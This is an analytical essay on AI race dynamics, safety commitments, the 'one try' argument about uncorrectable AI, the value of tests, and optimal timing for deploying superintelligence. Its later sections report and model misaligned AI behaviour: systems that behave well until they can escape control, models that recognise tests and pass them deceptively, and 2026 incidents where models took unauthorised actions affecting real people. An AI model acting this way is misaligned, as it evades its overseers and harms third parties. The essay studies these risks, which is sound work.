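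Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still discourage some deployments. The calculation may also overstate the amount needed. It assumes the developer loses the money only if the AI proves unsafe, whereas the proposal would take the money after any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of 200 has the same effect as a 10% chance of losing 2,000.

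Enforcement is a harder problem because the players in the model are sovereign states, and no regulator can make both the United States and China post the money. If only one did, the other would have an advantage. Tan also notes that a state expecting total dominance might accept losing the money.

The other proposal is a windfall clause, a promise to share the benefits of AGI with whoever comes second. To remove the suicide region, the second side's share must be at least

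$$S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}$$

In the example with a deployment cost of 9, this is about 48%, and it approaches 50% as the catastrophe gets worse. With an equal split, neither side gains by being first.

If AGI makes the winner completely dominant, nobody can force it to keep a promise to share its profits. Other countries could enforce the promise only if the winner weren't completely dominant, and then losing the race would be less frightening anyway. Sharing profits would also leave the winner's military advantage intact.

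Both remedies require inspectors who can tell how close a developer is to AGI and whether its system is safe. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, monitoring might intensify the race, because a country that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

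### What happened in 2026

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to develop AGI would necessarily gain the power to control the others. Leads in AI have been short so far. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, and rivals have continued to compete even with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's president thought might count as AGI. This record is weak evidence about the far more powerful system that Tan describes, especially if AI begins to improve itself. Short leads can also increase the pressure to race, because a developer that pauses for six months may fall behind.

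The assumption of identical risk looks weaker. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra less safe than its predecessor and shelved it, so the danger depends partly on which model a company chooses to deploy. Amodei similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers can make the risk of disaster very small by choosing well, and he rejects the idea that its probability is fixed. A company that believes this could race because it considers itself safer than its rivals. Amodei denies that this is Anthropic's strategy and says the company wants others to copy its safety practices.

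Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to measures such as liability. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, so this doesn't refute Tan. But it suggests that the companies see some value in slowing down together, which fits a coordination game better. The attack also may not have been the main reason for the endorsements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei's first concern was how quickly AI had advanced since about the summer.

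### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that set safeguards for each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

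Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

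Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, it had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

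The last reason is strong, because a company that promises the impossible is in effect promising to stop for good. The first is less convincing, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous may have reason to wait for the evidence. The old policy was meant to make the company wait even when waiting would hurt it.

Critics objected mainly to the loss of credibility. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. They asked why anyone else should commit if Anthropic could not. Mowshowitz also argues that the new policy rests on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May.

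In Tan's model, Anthropic's decision makes sense, because a company that pauses alone gives up the prize without reducing the danger. In a coordination game, dropping the promise also gives rivals less reason to expect restraint, an effect that Tan's model leaves out. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. That shows one company can influence the others, though writing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

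### Conditional and joint commitments

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

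These conditions mean Anthropic doesn't have to pause while a careless rival overtakes it. But they also don't require a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies, so it will have to use its own judgement.

Conditional promises may also fail to start a pause. If two companies each promise to pause only if the other does, both can keep their word by continuing. A joint commitment could avoid this by setting a common starting date, a clear limit on development and an inspector both sides trust. In the example with a danger of 50, inspections would need to make each side more than 60% confident that the other was complying. Near the end of a race, an agreement would also need to deter each side from suddenly trying to finish first.

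Anthropic has taken a step towards inspection by giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Amodei wants Congress to require such evaluators at other companies, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. But he opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

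In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this plan relies too heavily on a slowdown within the United States. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

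## AI that may be impossible to correct after deployment

An agreement between rivals could give them more time for testing, but the worst danger may not show up in tests. A misaligned AI system, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, can do only limited harm while people can shut it down. A misaligned system far more capable than people might behave well until nobody could stop it, and only then act on its aims.

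If people permanently lost control of an AI system, the key evidence might come too late to help anyone, because there would be no later decisions it could improve. By contrast, when a utility builds an overpriced reactor, other utilities can learn from the result. The operators of a solar geoengineering programme could wind it down slowly if it harmed the monsoon.

### The argument that there is only one try

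Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI until it behaves well instead of writing its aims into it, and they can't reliably tell from its parameters what its aims are.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a "Before", when no AI can overpower humanity, and an "After", when one can. People survive their failures and learn from them Before, but cannot recover from a failure After. Developers can test their safety methods only Before, but the methods have to work the first time After.

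Success with earlier AIs may not carry over to a more capable one, because the more capable AI may be able to escape human control. A misaligned AI with no chance of escaping would do best to cooperate, just as an aligned one would. If both behave the same way, then by Bayes' rule, observing good behaviour for any length of time does not change the probability that the AI is misaligned.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to launching a space probe. The Mars Observer cost $813 million and flew for 330 days, but its controllers lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could go out and repair the probe. The engineers had at least designed its parts, whereas AI developers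 understand much less about how their models work.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that countries should ban the development of advanced AI worldwide.

### What each model can teach about the next

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings more rewards, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where the ladder ends. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak replies that experience with AI so far does not fit this view. He adds that the book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely.

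The strongest case for gradual deployment is that each model provides evidence about the next. If a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers never have to extrapolate far and can fix the faults they find at each step. A misaligned AI would also have to judge correctly when it could succeed, and some would probably try too early and fail, which would warn everyone else. Barak expects that if systems were becoming harder to control, people would see safety failures increase long before any system could kill everyone.

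Time spent with AI of roughly human ability might help too. A commenter on *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, estimates that three years of working with such systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher argues that gradual progress would also make an agreement between the United States and China more plausible, because governments could see the danger in existing systems.

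Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barak's post that even if progress is gradual, safety methods must still carry over from Before to After. An AI's abilities can grow smoothly while its chance of a successful takeover rises abruptly, just as a prisoner who slowly files through the bars of a cell makes steady progress but can leave only at the end. The guards may hear the filing, though, and Barak is betting that they will. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would detect misaligned AI while they could still respond.

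### The calculation behind the first nuclear test

Scientists on the American atomic bomb project faced a similar problem. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could make the nitrogen in the air undergo fusion. If the reaction released enough heat to keep itself going, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. No small experiment could reproduce the temperatures of a nuclear explosion, so the scientists could judge this risk only by calculation before they exploded the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945.

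Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report the following year, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. For the reaction to spread, hot nitrogen would have to produce energy by fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. They concluded that a spreading reaction was unlikely, but said further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

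The three-in-a-million risk often attributed to the scientists is poor evidence of how much risk they thought they were taking. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had done the early calculations, later said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. The 1946 report gives no such probability.

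Nuclear weapons designers correctly predicted that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere, but they made a serious mistake nine years later. They expected the hydrogen bomb in the 1954 Castle Bravo test to release energy equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers made this mistake despite having good theories and years of experience with nuclear explosions, and AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts what a new model will try to do.

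### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, published in a journal in 2010, show how to allow for such mistakes. A calculated risk is really the risk if the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. The overall probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

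Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if so, the risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so a more precise calculation of the one in a billion would be useless.

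Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics. If the argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were only one in a billion, the overall risk would be one in a trillion, which is still tiny but far more than 10⁻⁴⁰.

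The best remedy for a possible flaw in a safety argument is a second, independent argument. For example, physicists defending the safety of a particle collider could also point out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's particles have hit the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two arguments that depend on the same assumption give much less protection.

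Safety arguments for AI start from much less certainty. Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 20%. The overall risk is then about 2.1%. Reducing the stated risk to 0.01% would lower the total only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of a flaw would lower it to 1.1%. An outside reviewer who looks for mistakes can therefore be worth more than another favourable result.

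The same formula helps with the dispute about gradual deployment. Suppose developers have released 20 models without a catastrophe. If the next model is of the same kind, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts its risk of catastrophe at 1/22, or about 4.5%. Suppose the risk is 50% if the next model has crossed into After, which would make the record irrelevant. Someone who is 90% sure that the record carries over should put the overall risk at about 9%, and someone who is 50% sure should put it at about 27%.

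With 200 safe models instead of 20, the first person's estimate would fall only to 5.4%. It cannot fall below 5%, because the 10% chance that the record is irrelevant stays the same. A longer record helps only if it also gives people reason to believe the next model will resemble the earlier ones.

### What a passed test is worth

A developer can test the new model itself, but the value of a pass depends on how often dangerous models fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned and that the test wrongly fails 5% of safe models. If it catches 80% of misaligned models, the probability of misalignment after a pass is

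$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = 0.05$$

If it catches only 30%, a pass lowers the probability to about 16%.

Suppose that deploying a safe model brings a benefit of 1. The last column shows the largest loss from a misaligned model at which deploying a model that has passed would still be worthwhile.

| Misaligned models caught | Probability of misalignment after a pass | After a failure | Largest acceptable loss after a pass |
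|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | – | 4 |
| 30% | 16% | 60% | 5.4 |
| 80% | 5% | 80% | 19 |
| 99% | 0.3% | 83% | 380 |

If the loss would be ten times the benefit, passing the 80% test justifies deployment, but passing the 30% test does not. If the loss were thousands of times the benefit, even the 99% test would be inadequate. Failures, however, are informative in every row. Failing the weak test triples the probability that the system is misaligned, so a developer should take a failure seriously even when a pass would be little evidence of safety.

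Running more tests helps if their errors are independent. Passing five different tests that each catch 30% of misaligned models would lower the probability of misalignment to about 5%, as would passing one test that catches 80%. But a model that can recognise tests may pass them all.

Suppose half of misaligned models recognise tests and always pass, while the 80% test works normally on the other half. One pass then lowers the probability of misalignment from 20% to 13.6%, and a second lowers it to 12.6%, but after ten passes it is back up to 17%. The misaligned models that remain nearly always pass, while a safe model has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests. Each further pass therefore slightly raises the probability of misalignment.

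### How well tests and training carried over in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued from experience with earlier Anthropic models that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in the new ones. It also argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly. The limitations it listed included the possibilities that abilities and behaviour could change suddenly with scale and that models could recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

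METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

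The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because if a model is safe mainly for lack of ability to do great harm, its safety is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe.

That protection may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low for the models Anthropic had in July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its assessment of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would also apply to some future ones. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer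 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR thought some of the conclusions might be overconfident, partly because models might recognise when they are being tested.

Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it scored better on that test but not on separate audits, so a good score can come from learning the test.

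In December Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, was less optimistic. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. But all of this concerns models that people can still correct, so it can't settle the question Yudkowsky and Soares raise.

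Some tests also caused real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations.

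Here, models behaved badly in the real world at least partly because they mistook it for a test. The more usual worry is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. In both cases the model's beliefs about its surroundings affect its behaviour, so a test result reliably predicts behaviour in deployment only if the model would act the same way in either setting.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than the one in the British test, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised the tests. Both explanations predict the same good results in testing but very different behaviour outside it.

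These incidents somewhat support the case for gradual deployment, because people noticed the failures and could respond. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That was a better diagnosis than the one in the company's letter to Congress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the letter attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and that the company later retreated from this explanation.

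The failures were hard to find, however. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records missed one of the four incidents, which had happened in January. Anthropic found that incident in August and then searched about 481 million records. Reviews before staff use or public release, like OpenAI's, can catch a failure only if someone finds it in time.

### How much risk to accept

If waiting makes AI safer, people still have to decide how long to wait. Powerful AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and waiting would delay those benefits. Two prominent models compare these benefits with the risk of extinction.

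*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) considers AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society should use it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. An average American's year of life is currently worth about six years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit is five years, which the current value already exceeds, so society should not use the AI at all.

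If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, how long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, society should use it for 40 years and accept a one-third chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction and a 57% rise in consumption. Someone who is already comfortable gains less from more money and has more to lose by dying.

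In a second model, all the risk comes when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction. In the last two columns, AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
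| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk because, as Jones explains, longer lives and extinction risk are measured in the same units.

The high figures come partly from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve the death rate, AI would only bring that benefit forward. Jones also treats the size of the risk as known and notes that it might be better to delay until safety work has reduced it. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* allows for progress on safety. After he corrected an error in August 2025, its results favoured a pause in some cases.

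Learning about the risk would be valuable even if the risk itself stayed the same. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, and the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. The average is 8%, so a planner who had to choose now would reject AI. If research could first reveal the true figure, she would adopt AI in the 1% case. The chance to learn before deciding has a quasi-option value, as it did in Hells Canyon, but Jones's model does not include it.

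### How long to wait

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day.

He first counts only the interests of people now alive. They can expect to live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence reduced their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore raise life expectancy if the chance *x* of killing everyone satisfied

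$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which means any risk below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either, because safety work can reduce the risk in the meantime. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let safety work reduce the risk at a rate *λ*. Without discounting, these assumptions imply that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

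$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{\lambda + m_0}$$

At that point, the reduction in risk from waiting a little longer no longer makes up for the people who would die in the meantime. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the rule gives these results:

| Reduction in risk each year | Launch when risk is | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | None | None |
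| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom finds that a yearly discount rate of 3% lengthens the delays, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life.

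The death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, probably makes the delays too short. Today's 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population each year. At that rate, the second row's cut-off would be about 6% instead of 19%, and the wait from a 50% risk would be almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The best estimates are probably between these figures, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

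The choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to count only existing people matters more. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, and Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that counting them could justify very long delays. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration he sees in the new paper abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the discussion of the paper expects people to quote its calculations in support of acceleration despite its caveats. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people count, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

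Even an analyst who counted future people might accept some risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting risks of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. It also warned that making AI safer might not reduce the danger, because selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks and so might respond by deploying it sooner.

### Pausing with the finished system

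Bostrom then separates the time needed to develop the system from any pause before deploying it. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. In some, speeding up development is worthwhile because it brings the windfall sooner.

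The plan depends on containing a finished system while people study it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the dangerous step is building a sufficiently capable system, whether or not anyone deploys it. The containment failures in 2026 involved much weaker models. The pause also has to hold despite pressure from rivals, who may be close behind.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later. It could also drive AI development into secret or military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended, and people would have had less experience with weaker systems.

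Bostrom also lets test results determine when to launch. At the start of the pause, nobody knows the risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. As safety work reduces it, researchers run new tests. They launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, this policy responds to evidence rather than setting a fixed delay. As with staged funding, the tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

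This model makes the convenient assumption that a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 99% risk fails 99% of the time. The average risk starts at 50%, and passing one test lowers it to about 20%, even before counting any further safety work.

If systems with a risk of 80% or more instead recognised the test and always passed, a pass would leave the average risk at about 51%, slightly higher than before. Waiting for more such results would be pointless. A pause could still be worthwhile, but only if researchers used it to make the system safer or to find evidence that does not depend on how the system behaves, for example by learning to read its aims from its internal workings.
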